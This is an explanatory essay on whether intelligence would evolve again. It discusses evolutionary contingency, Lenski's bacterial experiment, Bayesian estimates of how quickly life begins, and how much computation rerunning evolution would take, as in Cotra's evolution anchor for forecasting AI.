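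Shulman's slides leave three possibilities open. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, a hard step may separate clever animals from people, or the worm-like ancestor may have had a nervous system that happened to be easy to extend.

### Gould and Conway Morris

Biologists disagree more broadly about whether evolution would repeat itself. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape and replaying it. He doubted that "anything like *Homo sapiens* would ever evolve again", even in a million replays. He thought contingency dominated evolution, meaning that small events changed everything that came after them and could easily have gone differently.

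Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, thinks that organisms have only a limited number of good solutions and that evolution keeps finding them. His examples in *Evolution* (2010) include even microbes. Bacteria and archaea, two ancient branches of single-celled life, each evolved a rotating motor for swimming. He is less optimistic about how often life begins, and his 2003 book *Life's Solution* is subtitled *Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*.

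Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a replay. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, point out that Gould sometimes described restarting life from identical conditions and sometimes from slightly different ones. The two sides also emphasised different outcomes. Powell, Mikhalevich and Clayton, in *Convergent minds*, note that Gould's argument was mainly about the body plans of animals. If a replay produced an intelligent mollusc instead of us, Gould would be right about *Homo sapiens*, and the evolutionary argument would be just as strong.

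### Twelve populations of bacteria

The biologist Richard Lenski had started a small version of Gould's experiment in 1988, although Gould thought nobody could perform it. Lenski founded 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone and gave them identical conditions, with a limited supply of glucose. His team freezes a sample of each population every 500 generations and can revive them later.

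Most results were similar across the populations. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* reports that a typical population's fitness rose by about 70% over 50,000 generations, while two typical populations differed by only a few percent.

The main exception involved citrate, a chemical in the flasks that *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to use it, which allowed its numbers to increase several-fold. None of the other 11 populations had evolved this ability after more than 65,000 generations.

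In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) investigated why. Citrate use might have required a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time. Or this population might first have acquired mutations that made citrate use easier to evolve, in which case bacteria from later in its history should evolve it again more often. To test this, the researchers revived bacteria from 16 points in the population's history and replayed its evolution thousands of times. Citrate use evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, which suggests that at least one preparatory mutation had occurred by then.

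*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) gives part of the reason for the long wait. The ability to use citrate would have slightly helped the original bacteria, but mutants that had it couldn't compete with others that were rapidly getting better at using glucose. Those improvements then made citrate use harmful. Further mutations made it slightly helpful again, and by then competition had eased enough for the citrate users to survive and improve.

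The interpretation is still disputed. Researchers have since obtained other citrate-using mutants through prolonged, intense selection for the ability. Minnich and Hovde, who worked on such experiments, question whether the rarity of citrate use in Lenski's flasks shows contingency in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025). At the least, the difficulty of a step depends on what selection rewards as well as on the organism. A trait that takes 31,000 generations to appear in one setting may be much easier to obtain by deliberate selection.

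### From bacteria to minds

Lenski could observe the 11 populations that did not evolve citrate use as well as the one that did. Suppose only citrate users could do science. They would know of one success but couldn't tell whether the rate was 1 in 12 or 1 in 12 million. Similarly, we know that intelligence evolved on Earth, but we can't tell from that how often it evolves on other planets.

The replays also illustrate shared luck. A researcher who had only samples from after generation 20,000 might see citrate use evolve several times without learning how improbable the preparatory mutations had been. Crows and octopuses are a little like replays from the worm-like ancestor, which may have been prepared in a similar way. In another of Lenski's populations, one lineage eventually beat an initially fitter rival because it was more likely to produce very useful mutations. An early nervous system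 could have had the same kind of hidden advantage.

The worry about crows' brains also has a parallel in Lenski's populations, which reached similar fitness on glucose but differed considerably on other foods. Similarly, two animals may do equally well on a puzzle but have very different potential for further evolution.

Lenski's bacteria show that contingency can matter even under strong natural selection, but not how often it mattered in the evolution of minds. They have no nervous systems, don't grow from embryos and live in nearly constant conditions. Contingent outcomes can also be probable. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* counts a mutation as contingent if its benefit depends on earlier mutations, which may themselves be very likely. The study found that this kind of contingency was frequent, even though the populations were extremely similar.

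Blount and colleagues' 2018 review covers 51 laboratory studies as well as comparisons of species in nature. It concludes that evolution is surprisingly repeatable among close relatives, but that different outcomes become more likely the longer ago their lineages split. Tool use in several kinds of monkey is therefore less surprising than problem solving in octopuses, whose ancestors separated from ours more than half a billion years ago, and octopuses are better evidence that intelligence doesn't depend on one particular evolutionary history.

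## How much can one history of life tell us?

The intelligence of octopuses and crows is not evidence about the steps that came before animals, such as the origins of life and of complex cells, because all animals inherited the results of the same events. For those steps we have little more than one sequence of dates. Several researchers have used these dates to estimate how often life and intelligence should arise. Some conclude that life probably starts quickly on planets like ours, while others conclude that we may well be alone in the visible universe. Much of this disagreement comes from their different priors.

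### From a date to a rate

Suppose that abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living chemistry, has a constant chance of happening per unit of time once a planet becomes habitable. If the rate is λ per billion years, then

P(life has started by time t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

If life arises at an average rate of 10 times per billion years, it almost always starts within a planet's first billion years, but at a rate of 0.001 times per billion years, it does so on about one planet in 1,000.

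In *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2011), Spiegel and Turner use this model to examine the popular argument that life must start easily because it started early here. They accept that the real process was probably a long chain of events, perhaps with several possible routes, but they treat it as a black box because nobody knows enough to justify a more detailed model.

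If we had picked the Earth at random, an early start would be powerful evidence. Life within 200 million years is about 4,300 times more probable at a rate of 10 than at a rate of 0.001. But we could not have found ourselves on a lifeless planet, or on one where life began too late for anyone to have evolved by now. So we have to compare the Earth only with planets where life began in time:

P(life by t₁, given life by t₂) = (1 − e^(−λt₁)) / (1 − e^(−λt₂))

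Here t₁ is the date of the first evidence of life, and t₂ is the latest date at which life could have started and still left enough time for us to evolve. This probability is close to 1 if the rate is very high and close to t₁/t₂ if the rate is very low, however low it gets. The Bayes factor for fast over very slow abiogenesis is therefore about t₂/t₁. With t₁ at 0.2 billion years and t₂ at 3 billion, that is 15, and the factor of 4,300 shrinks to 13.

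Spiegel and Turner tried several sets of dates, counted from when the Earth became habitable.

| Case | First evidence of life (billion years) | Latest useful start (billion years) | Bayes factor for fast abiogenesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 0.01 | 3.0 | 300 |
| Optimistic | 0.2 | 3.0 | 15 |
| Conservative | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

In one version of the conservative case, evolution takes at least 3.1 billion years to get from the first life to people. For people to exist by now, life had to begin within 0.9 billion years, so evidence of it after 0.8 billion years is hardly surprising. An early start is weaker evidence that life begins easily if evolution takes longer afterwards. The factor of 300 is only an illustration, since there is no direct evidence that life began within 10 million years.

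### Three priors, three answers

To get from a Bayes factor to a credence we need a prior, and it isn't obvious which prior represents ignorance of a rate. Spiegel and Turner compared spreading credence evenly over the rate λ, over its order of magnitude, and over the average waiting time, 1/λ. The table uses their formula and the optimistic dates to give the credence that the rate is below one per billion years. Rates are capped at 1,000 per billion years, and the last two rows also exclude rates below 0.001.

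| Credence spread evenly over | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The rate | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Orders of magnitude of the rate | 50% | About 10% |
| The average waiting time | 99.9% | 99.4% |

(For the middle row they report 12%, though the formula gives about 9%.) The evidence changes almost nothing in the first and last rows, because someone who starts with either of those priors is already nearly certain of the answer, although both priors can look neutral.

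Lineweaver and Davis had earlier concluded from life's early start on Earth that life is probably common. In effect, they treated every value of the probability that life arises within a billion years as equally likely. For small values, this is the same as the prior in the first row, and Spiegel and Turner argue that Lineweaver and Davis's conclusion came almost entirely from that prior.

Spiegel and Turner prefer the middle prior because it doesn't assume that we know even roughly how large the rate is. But it still needs a lower limit. If we extend it down to a rate of 10^−22, roughly one origin of life in the visible universe, the final credence in a rate below one per billion years is about 38% instead of 10%. They conclude that life's early start should encourage people who hope for life elsewhere but can't make them confident.

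### Comparing fast with slow

Spiegel and Turner had to assume how long evolution needs to produce intelligence after life begins. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, estimated this time from the dates as well. In his model, life appears at one constant rate, intelligence then appears at another, and both must happen within the habitable window, T. He dates the start of the window to 4.404 billion years ago, when, according to mineral evidence, the Earth had liquid water. He expects it to close in 0.9 billion years, when plants run out of carbon dioxide, so T is 5.304 billion years.

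Kipping also looked for a prior that needs no arbitrary limits. He imagined rerunning the Earth's history many times and put the prior on f, the fraction of reruns that succeed. His preferred prior is proportional to 1/√(f(1 − f)), which gives most weight to fractions near 0 and 1. He reasons that a process usually works nearly every time or hardly ever, and the laws of nature would have to be finely tuned to make it work half the time.

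His main result avoids priors on the rates by comparing extreme hypotheses. Let t be the time from the start of the window to the first evidence of life. Life began at some unknown point in that interval, so it took between 0 and t to appear. Intelligence then took between 4.404 − t and 4.404 billion years.

If both steps are very slow, then on the rare planets that succeed, the two waiting times are equally likely to be any pair that adds up to less than T. On a graph with one waiting time on each axis, those pairs fill a triangle with an area of T²/2. The pairs that fit the Earth's dates fill a square with an area of t², so their probability is 2t²/T². If life starts almost at once and only intelligence is slow, the second waiting time is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and T. The probability of the Earth's dates is then t/T. Dividing this by the first probability gives the odds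 for fast abiogenesis:

(t/T) / (2t²/T²) = T/(2t)

This works only if the square fits inside the triangle, which requires T to be at least 2t plus the time from the first evidence of life to us. With Kipping's dates, t can't exceed the 0.9 billion years that remain. He gives a longer formula for later dates. The result is a minimum because, in his model, faster evolution of intelligence can only raise the odds for fast abiogenesis.

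| First evidence of life | Age (billion years) | t (billion years) | Minimum odds for fast abiogenesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil microbial mats in Greenland | 3.7 | 0.7 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon in ancient zircon crystals, disputed | 4.1 | 0.304 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Estimated age of the last universal common ancestor | 4.2 | 0.204 | 13 to 1 |

The last row comes from Kipping's *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025). He points out that this is the first date to give odds above 10 to 1, which statisticians often call strong evidence. The odds stay above 11 to 1 however much longer the biosphere lasts. They would still be about 10 to 1 if an unknown civilisation had already existed 535 million years ago, which would have left evolution much less time.

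The minimum is less secure if intelligence needed several hard steps. Kipping treats everything after the origin of life as one process. If four hard steps were needed after that origin, as in some versions of Carter's model, an early origin would be less surprising even on planets where life rarely starts, because intelligence could evolve only if life began early enough to leave time for all four. The same reasoning then gives odds of about 5.6 to 1 rather than 13 to 1.

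The effect of odds of 13 to 1 also depends on the prior. They raise a 50% credence in fast abiogenesis to 93%, but a 1% credence only to 12%. All very low rates fit the dates equally well, so the dates are no stronger evidence against one origin of life per trillion galaxies than against one per thousand planets.

### How old is the last common ancestor?

The last universal common ancestor, or LUCA, is the organism from which all living cells descend. In *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024) dated it with a molecular clock, which uses dated fossils and chemical traces to convert genetic differences between living organisms into time. Dating the root of the tree of life is hard because errors build up towards it, so the researchers used five pairs of genes, each produced by a duplication before LUCA. Both copies passed through the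 same later splits between lineages, so each split appears twice in the family tree of the genes, and one dated fossil can calibrate it in both places.

They put LUCA at about 4.2 billion years old, with a 95% interval of 4.09 to 4.33 billion. Their composite estimate is wider, from 3.94 to 4.52 billion. An age of 4.09 billion years would lower Kipping's odds to 8.4 to 1, and an age of 3.94 billion to 5.7 to 1. The upper end of the composite range can't be right on his timetable, because the Earth had no oceans yet.

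Specialists have reservations about such dates. Teng and Zhang (2025), in *Inferring ancestral age and metabolic traits*, call the LUCA estimate the most precise so far. But they note that very few suitable gene pairs exist, and that researchers still need to check whether lineages ever acquired these genes from other microbes instead of inheriting them. They also describe the early fossils and chemical traces used to calibrate molecular clocks as scarce and ambiguous. Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us*, repeats the range of 4.09 to 4.33 billion years, but cautions that interpretations of the early record must allow for non-biological influences.

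Neither of these commentaries proposes a different date. Kipping says the LUCA date is a recent estimate and may not stand up to scrutiny. If it doesn't, his odds return to 8.7 to 1, or to 3.8 to 1 for anyone who also doubts the zircon evidence.

Moody and colleagues also estimate that LUCA had about 2,600 proteins, as many as some modern bacteria. If they are right about both its age and its genes, a cell that complex existed within about 200 million years of the first oceans. This will encourage people who already think life starts easily, but others may take it as a reason to distrust the molecular clock.

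### Three to two against intelligence

For intelligence, the dates are much less informative. Kipping could rule out very fast evolution, since intelligence took billions of years to evolve here. He then compared very slow rates with the average over all possible rates and got Bayes factors of 1.4 to 1.6 in favour of slow rates, depending on the prior and the date used for the first life. He summarises this as odds of 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely evolve again if the Earth's history were rerun. That would raise a credence of 50% to only 60%.

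Suppose that life starts at once and that intelligence then takes 5.3 billion years on average, the same as the habitable window. Intelligence would evolve in time on about 63% of planets like ours, which is easily enough to count as non-hard. If it took a trillion times longer on average, almost no planet would produce it. Yet the second hypothesis makes our date of arrival only about 1.45 times more probable than the first does. The evolutionary argument needs evidence that distinguishes these two hypotheses, and the date provides hardly any.

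### A chain of transitions

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, reached a far more pessimistic conclusion by applying similar methods to more dates. They considered up to four transitions: the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. For each transition, they gave equal probability to every order of magnitude of the expected waiting time, from a few minutes (about as long as a fast bacterium takes to divide) to 10^19 years. They then calculated the chance that a planet like the Earth would complete every transition before it became uninhabitable.

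| Transitions included | Credence that the chance exceeds 1%, before the dates | The same, after the dates | Credence that it exceeds 1 in 10^12, after the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 25% |
| With complex cells | 27% | 0.2% | 5.9% |
| With complex cells and sex | 18% | 0.03% | 1.4% |

As in Carter's argument, the dates nearly eliminate short waiting times but not long ones, so the result depends on the prior probability of waits of up to 10^19 years. It also depends on how many transitions are listed, because each extra one lowers the values in the first column even before the dates are considered.

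Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much they would have to change their prior to overturn the result. With three transitions, they would have to lower the longest expected wait the prior allows from 10^19 years to about 40 billion years to give even 10% credence to a chance of success above 10%. They consider that limit unreasonably low, because a transition might need many rare parts to come together. Their main illustration is a protein searching at random through more than 10^285 possible shapes. This argument again assumes random assembly, and it applies only to transitions that cumulative selection couldn't achieve in stages. It is a good reason to give very long waits some credence, but not to give a wait of 10^19 years as much credence as a wait of 10^10 years.

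The exact dates matter too. For the origins of life and complex cells alone, the researchers also allowed for wide uncertainty about when each occurred. Their credence in a chance above 1% was then 16%, compared with 4% in a similar calculation with fixed dates.

They tested the objection that a lack of oxygen delayed evolution, which Mills and colleagues later developed in detail. They assumed that intelligence couldn't evolve before land vertebrates, which couldn't evolve until the air had enough oxygen. This made fast transitions much more credible, but over 60% of the credence still went to chances below 1 in 10^12. Very slow rates remain credible for the same reason as before. They acknowledge that the result reverses under the Self-Indication Assumption. They point to that assumption's strange implications but leave open whether it is correct.

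### Why multiplying best guesses misleads

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) examines a related mistake in attempts to explain why we see no aliens when the galaxy has so many stars. People often approach this puzzle with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors. These include the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets that develop life, and the average lifetime of a civilisation. Most users put in one best guess for each factor.

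A toy example shows what goes wrong. Suppose a star must meet nine conditions to produce a civilisation, and we know only that the probability of each lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. The best guess for each is 0.1. Multiplying nine of these gives one chance in a billion per star, so a galaxy with 100 billion stars should have 100 civilisations. The chance that it has none is about e^(−100), or 3.7 × 10^−44.

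Sandberg and colleagues instead drew each of the nine probabilities at random from its range, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. The galaxy was empty in 21.45% of the trials. The average number of civilisations is still 100, but a few trials with thousands of civilisations raise the average, and half of the trials have an expected number below about 9. A few probabilities near zero are enough to make the product tiny. If we use 0.1 for all nine, we rule this out without evidence.

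Sandberg, Drexler and Ord then replaced the toy ranges with their own judgement of what scientists know. Their range for the rate of abiogenesis has a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude around a median of one origin per habitable planet. The average number of civilisations in the galaxy is 27 million, but they find a 52% chance that we are alone in it and a 38% chance that we are alone in the visible universe. When they built the ranges from other people's published guesses, those chances were 30% and 10%.

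These percentages also depend on priors, especially the prior for abiogenesis. Every case in which we are alone in the visible universe requires life to start very rarely. If we accept Kipping's 13 to 1 in favor of fast abiogenesis and apply it to the distribution behind these percentages, the 38% falls to roughly 5%. At 3.8 to 1, it falls to about 16%.

If we are alone for the reasons this model gives, that would not count against the evolutionary argument. Sandberg and colleagues assume that intelligence arises on somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and all of the planets that have life, so the rarity in their model comes from life rather than intelligence. Engineers don't need to repeat the origin of life to build an intelligent machine. The model also doesn't support the view that intelligence is not hard to evolve, because its range for intelligence comes from earlier writers' guesses rather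 than evidence.

### The observation that would matter most

An earlier date for the first life on Earth can help only a little. Kipping's odds would reach 100 to 1 only if life left evidence within about 27 million years of the first oceans, and few rocks from that time survive.

A second, independent origin of life would be much stronger evidence, because we could have existed without it. Spiegel and Turner considered the case of Mars, supposing it was suitable for life for half a billion years. At a rate of 10 per billion years, life would almost certainly have started there. At a rate of 0.001, the chance is 1 in 2,000, and at 10^−22 it is practically zero. The lower the rate, the more strongly such a discovery would count against it, which is not true of an early date for life on Earth. Biologists would have to show that the Martian organisms were not relatives of ours carried between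 the planets by meteorites. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that any life on Mars would share an ancestor with life on Earth.

The discovery could make intelligence look rarer, though. In Sandberg and colleagues' model, the main explanation for the empty sky is that life is rare. If life turned out to be common, the sky would have to look empty for another reason: the later steps are unlikely, civilisations are short-lived, or we can't see them.

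A repeat of one of those later steps would be more direct evidence about premise (2′), that intelligence was non-hard for evolution. Suppose biologists found complex cells with a separate origin on Earth, and evolution had 3.8 billion years to produce them. The probability of a second origin in that time is about 98% if the expected wait is a billion years, but about 4 in a million if it is a million billion years. The find would favour the shorter wait by a factor of more than 250,000, but it would not show how hard it was to get from complex cells to people. A signal from an independently evolved civilisation would be evidence about every step, and it would be stronger the fewer planets astronomers had searched before finding it.

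## How much computation would it take to repeat evolution?

Engineers might try to rerun something like the history of life on a computer. Premise (3″) of the argument from evolutionary algorithms is that computers will soon be fast enough for this. To judge that premise, researchers have tried to estimate how much computation it would take. They measure computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and computing speed in FLOP/s, or operations per second.

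### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom first consider what a simulation of evolution could leave out. If the important ideas for AI lie in the structure of nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old, the simulation can start with the first nervous systems and ignore organisms without them. That excludes most living things, since about 5 × 10^30 bacteria and other simple cells are alive today, compared with about 10^19 insects.

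An evolutionary program also has to test each candidate, which usually takes more computation than anything else. Testing a brain probably means letting it develop, learn and act, so Shulman and Bostrom count neurons rather than animals. A honeybee has almost a million neurons, a fruit fly about 100,000, and many smaller insects only a few thousand. Shulman and Bostrom deliberately guess high by assuming that every insect has as many neurons as a fruit fly. That gives 10^24 insect neurons in the world, which they multiply by ten to cover other animals. Humans add almost nothing to the total, because fewer than 10 million people lived at any one time before farming, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

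To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the simulation must run a billion times faster than life. The speed required is therefore

10^25 neurons × 10^9 × (FLOP/s per neuron)

The last factor depends on how much of a neuron's behaviour matters, which nobody knows.

| How the simulation treats neurons | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed (FLOP/s) | Total over the year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
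| As groups, without modelling each one | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| As very simple units | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| With realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| The same, with each neuron divided into many parts | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

These factors give a range of 10^34 to 10^44 FLOP/s, but Shulman and Bostrom report 10^31 to 10^44. Their lower figure appears to be a mistake, since it would allow only one operation per neuron every 17 minutes.

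The correction strengthens their argument. They compare the range with Japan's K computer, then the world's fastest at 10^16 FLOP/s, and assume that hardware improves tenfold every 6.7 years. After a century, that would give about 10^31 FLOP/s, which almost reaches the bottom of the printed range but is a thousand times too slow for the bottom of the corrected one.

The last column of the table gives total computation, so that it can be compared with the computation used to train an AI system, which is also a total. Each total is the speed multiplied by about 3 × 10^7, the number of seconds in a year. The total stays the same if the project takes ten years on a computer a tenth as fast.

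### The evolution anchor

Cotra made a similar estimate for her 2020 forecast, but she counted worms. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft review of the criticisms, set out her calculation:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

The first factor, 10^16 seconds, is roughly how long neurons have existed. It equals about 320 million years, and the true figure is two or three times larger, but the difference hardly matters here. The other two factors come from assuming that our average ancestor did about as much computation as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time.

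The result is close to the lowest total in the table above, but this is partly coincidence. Cotra's worms together perform 10^25 FLOP/s. Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons give the same total if each needs only one operation per second, but a total about a million times larger if the simulation must reproduce their electrical behaviour realistically.

The evolution anchor was one of six in Cotra's forecast. *Grokking bioanchors* (2022), a guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives each anchor's typical value and weight.

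| Basis of the estimate | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| Human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
| All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

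The three neural network anchors assume a network that does about as much computation per second as a human brain. They differ in the horizon, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network improved it. A short horizon is up to 17 minutes, a medium one up to 12 days and a long one up to 32 years. The genome anchor assumes a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

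Each figure is the amount of computation needed with 2020 methods. Cotra's model then allowed for better algorithms, cheaper computing and larger budgets, and gave a 47% chance of AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution by 2050 and a 78% chance by 2100.

The evolution anchor mostly serves as an upper bound. If human designers are at least as efficient as natural selection, they shouldn't need more computation than it used. Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method is useful, even though he agrees with most of the specific criticisms of it. But several critics think 10^41 is too low, and if they are right, it isn't an upper bound.

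### Simulating the world as well

A simulated brain needs something to respond to. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that Cotra counted the computation needed to simulate neurons but not the environment in which they evolved. He compared this with AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go. Its designers had to simulate the board as well as the player.

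He suggested two environments for comparison, the video game *Minecraft* and a model of the Earth's atmosphere. Ahuja and Schmidt estimated how much computation the hardware for each would perform if it ran for the whole history of neurons. They got 5 × 10^27 FLOP for *Minecraft* and at least 4 × 10^29 FLOP for the atmosphere. Adding even the larger figure to 10^41 FLOP increases it by less than one part in 200 billion.

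The objection may be more serious than that suggests, because one copy of *Minecraft* can't provide a world for 10^21 worms. If every worm needed its own copy, the total would be 5 × 10^48 FLOP, or 50 million times the anchor. A shared world would need far less computation. If engineers used as much computation for the world as for the brains, the total would be only twice the anchor, and they would have about 20 billion FLOP/s for each square metre of the Earth's surface. The size of the correction therefore depends on how much detail animals need to evolve intelligence, and on how much of it they can share.

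Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the simplest world that would do, and made little progress. They also saw that an estimate based on a guess about that world would no longer be anchored to what happened on Earth, and this anchor was the method's attraction.

In *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a blogger who writes as Meandering Moose proposes simulating every atom, since evolution changes molecules of DNA. Ahuja and Schmidt report that the estimate starts with 10^10 people of 10^28 atoms each and multiplies by a million to account for everything else. At one operation per atom per second, the total is 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt think one operation per second is far too few to simulate an atom, and they find no justification for the factor of a million.

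We have little reason to think that intelligence can evolve only in a world copied atom by atom. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment could even be better than nature's, if engineers designed it to reward abstract reasoning instead of fast reflexes. They also mention giving simulated brains robot bodies in the real world, so that the physics wouldn't need to be simulated. But those robots would have to live at the speed of real animals, so repeating the important stages might take millions of years.

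### Counting energy instead

Ege Erdil, a forecaster, tried to avoid these questions by estimating how much computation the Earth's energy supply could support. The planet receives about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Dividing the yearly energy supply by that minimum gives at most about 10^47 erasures a year.

Erdil then reduced his estimate because one FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, real systems use far more energy than the minimum, most of the Earth's energy doesn't contribute to evolution, and the Earth is about 100 times warmer than the temperature in his first step. This left about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. The energy supply is well known, but the reductions are guesses that together could be anywhere from 10 to 13 orders of magnitude.

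Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the energy that a human body or brain uses per FLOP. They reasoned that people turn energy into computation more efficiently than the Earth does on average, so this should still give an upper bound. They recommended a bound of 1.79 × 10^40 FLOP, about a sixth of Cotra's figure. But their results give an upper bound of 1.67 × 10^40, based on the body's energy use, and a best guess of 1.79 × 10^37, so the recommended number seems to mix the two.

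Their bound is also hard to reproduce. A person uses about 100 joules a second, and Cotra estimated that the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, which gives 10^13 FLOP per joule. The Earth receives 4 × 10^33 joules in a billion years, enough for 4 × 10^46 FLOP at that rate. One could get down to about 10^40 by assuming that brains perform only 10^12 FLOP/s, the lowest estimate they cite, and that life used only a thousandth of the energy. But an upper bound should use high values for uncertain quantities. So their revision is a weak reason to lower the anchor, and a factor of six would make little difference anyway.

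### If one Earth is not enough

All these figures are for a single run of the Earth's history, and the observation selection effect hides how often such runs fail. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil pointed out that the cost should be divided by the probability that a run succeeds:

expected cost = cost of one run / probability of success

| Chance that a run succeeds | Expected cost (FLOP) |
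|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 × 10^41 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10^44 |
| 1 in 10^12 | 10^53 |
| 1 in 10^1000 | 10^1041 |

If intelligence evolves on only one in 1,000 planets like the Earth, repeating evolution would take, on average, 1,000 times as much computation as if it evolved on every one. An unlucky project would need more. A thousand runs have only a 63% chance of producing intelligence at least once, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000 runs.

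The anchor starts with the first neurons, so the relevant probability is the chance of getting from there to human-level intelligence. If intelligent life is rare only because life rarely begins, the anchor needs no correction.

The AI researcher John Schulman (not the Shulman of Shulman and Bostrom) objected to multiplying by the full number of planets. He argued that running N separate computations and picking the best is much less useful than running one computation N times as long. If evolution needed luck of 1 in N, the estimate should therefore be multiplied by much less than N. Erdil agreed, but replied that in an infinite universe N has no limit, so even a correction that grows slowly with N could become arbitrarily large.

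Erdil later put the correction at no more than six orders of magnitude, which would raise the anchor to at most 10^47 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt note that this limit depends heavily on Hanson's model of how often civilisations arise. Erdil also suggested that no correction is needed if the abilities that matter evolved within the last 10 million years, because that is too short a time for a typical hard step. But under Carter's model, a hard step could have ended in that period, and one very lucky step is enough to greatly increase the computation needed to repeat evolution.

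Unlike planets, engineers can save their work. Lenski's team froze samples of its bacteria and restarted evolution from the useful ones. Suppose that evolution after the first neurons had two lucky stages, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and each taking half of the computation. If engineers started from the beginning every time, they would need about a million complete runs, or 10^47 FLOP. If they instead repeated the first stage until it worked, saved the result and then repeated the second, they would need about 1,000 attempts at each stage. That would take as much computation as 1,000 complete runs, or 10^44 FLOP. As in Dawkins's program, keeping partial successes means that the numbers of attempts at each stage are added instead of multiplied.

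This works only if the engineers can recognise partial success. If the worm-like ancestor of people and octopuses had some inconspicuous feature that later made intelligence possible, they might not know which worms to select in the simulation.

### Why engineers could need far less

Shulman and Bostrom list several ways in which natural selection was inefficient at producing intelligence because it was not directed at that goal. A cleverer brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so selection often works against it. In dangerous places, animals die before they can benefit from learning. Much of selection acts on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects.

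Engineers could avoid most of this waste. They could reward intelligence directly, set gradually harder tests, and step in when a population stops improving. They might also judge a candidate brain from a short test instead of simulating its whole life.

AI designers don't have to use evolutionary algorithms. They usually train neural networks by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the network's errors and then adjusts all the weights at once. An animal's survival gives far less information, because it doesn't show which of its many genes helped. Marius Hobbhahn, another critic of Cotra's forecast, thought evolutionary algorithms were so inefficient by comparison that he would cut the evolution anchor's weight in the forecast from 10% to 3%.

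Shulman and Bostrom could find no basis for estimating the total saving, and wrote that it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Those savings would reduce the simple-unit total of 3 × 10^44 FLOP to 3 × 10^39, 3 × 10^34 or 3 × 10^19. The first is far out of reach by present standards, while the last is thousands of times less than the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. An estimate this uncertain can't show whether premise (3″) is true. The larger the assumed saving, the more the conclusion depends on the cleverness of engineers, as with premise (3′).

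### What happened to the forecast

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander thinks most of the premises of Cotra's framework held up well. Progress since 2020 came largely from more computation, and Cotra was close on how much companies would spend on it and how fast its price would fall. But Alexander considers her median date of about 2050 roughly twenty years too late.

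Alexander blames this mainly on Cotra's estimate of progress in algorithms. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected effective computation to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Effective computation is the amount of computation adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it. Alexander cites a 2025 review by John Crox, based on Epoch AI's data, which found that physical computation alone was growing that fast. Algorithms were also becoming about three times as efficient each year, so effective computation was growing 10.7-fold a year.

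Cotra had assumed that algorithms would improve by only about 30% a year. Her main source was a study of programs that classify images, which found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for more general AI, and wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones like classifying images.

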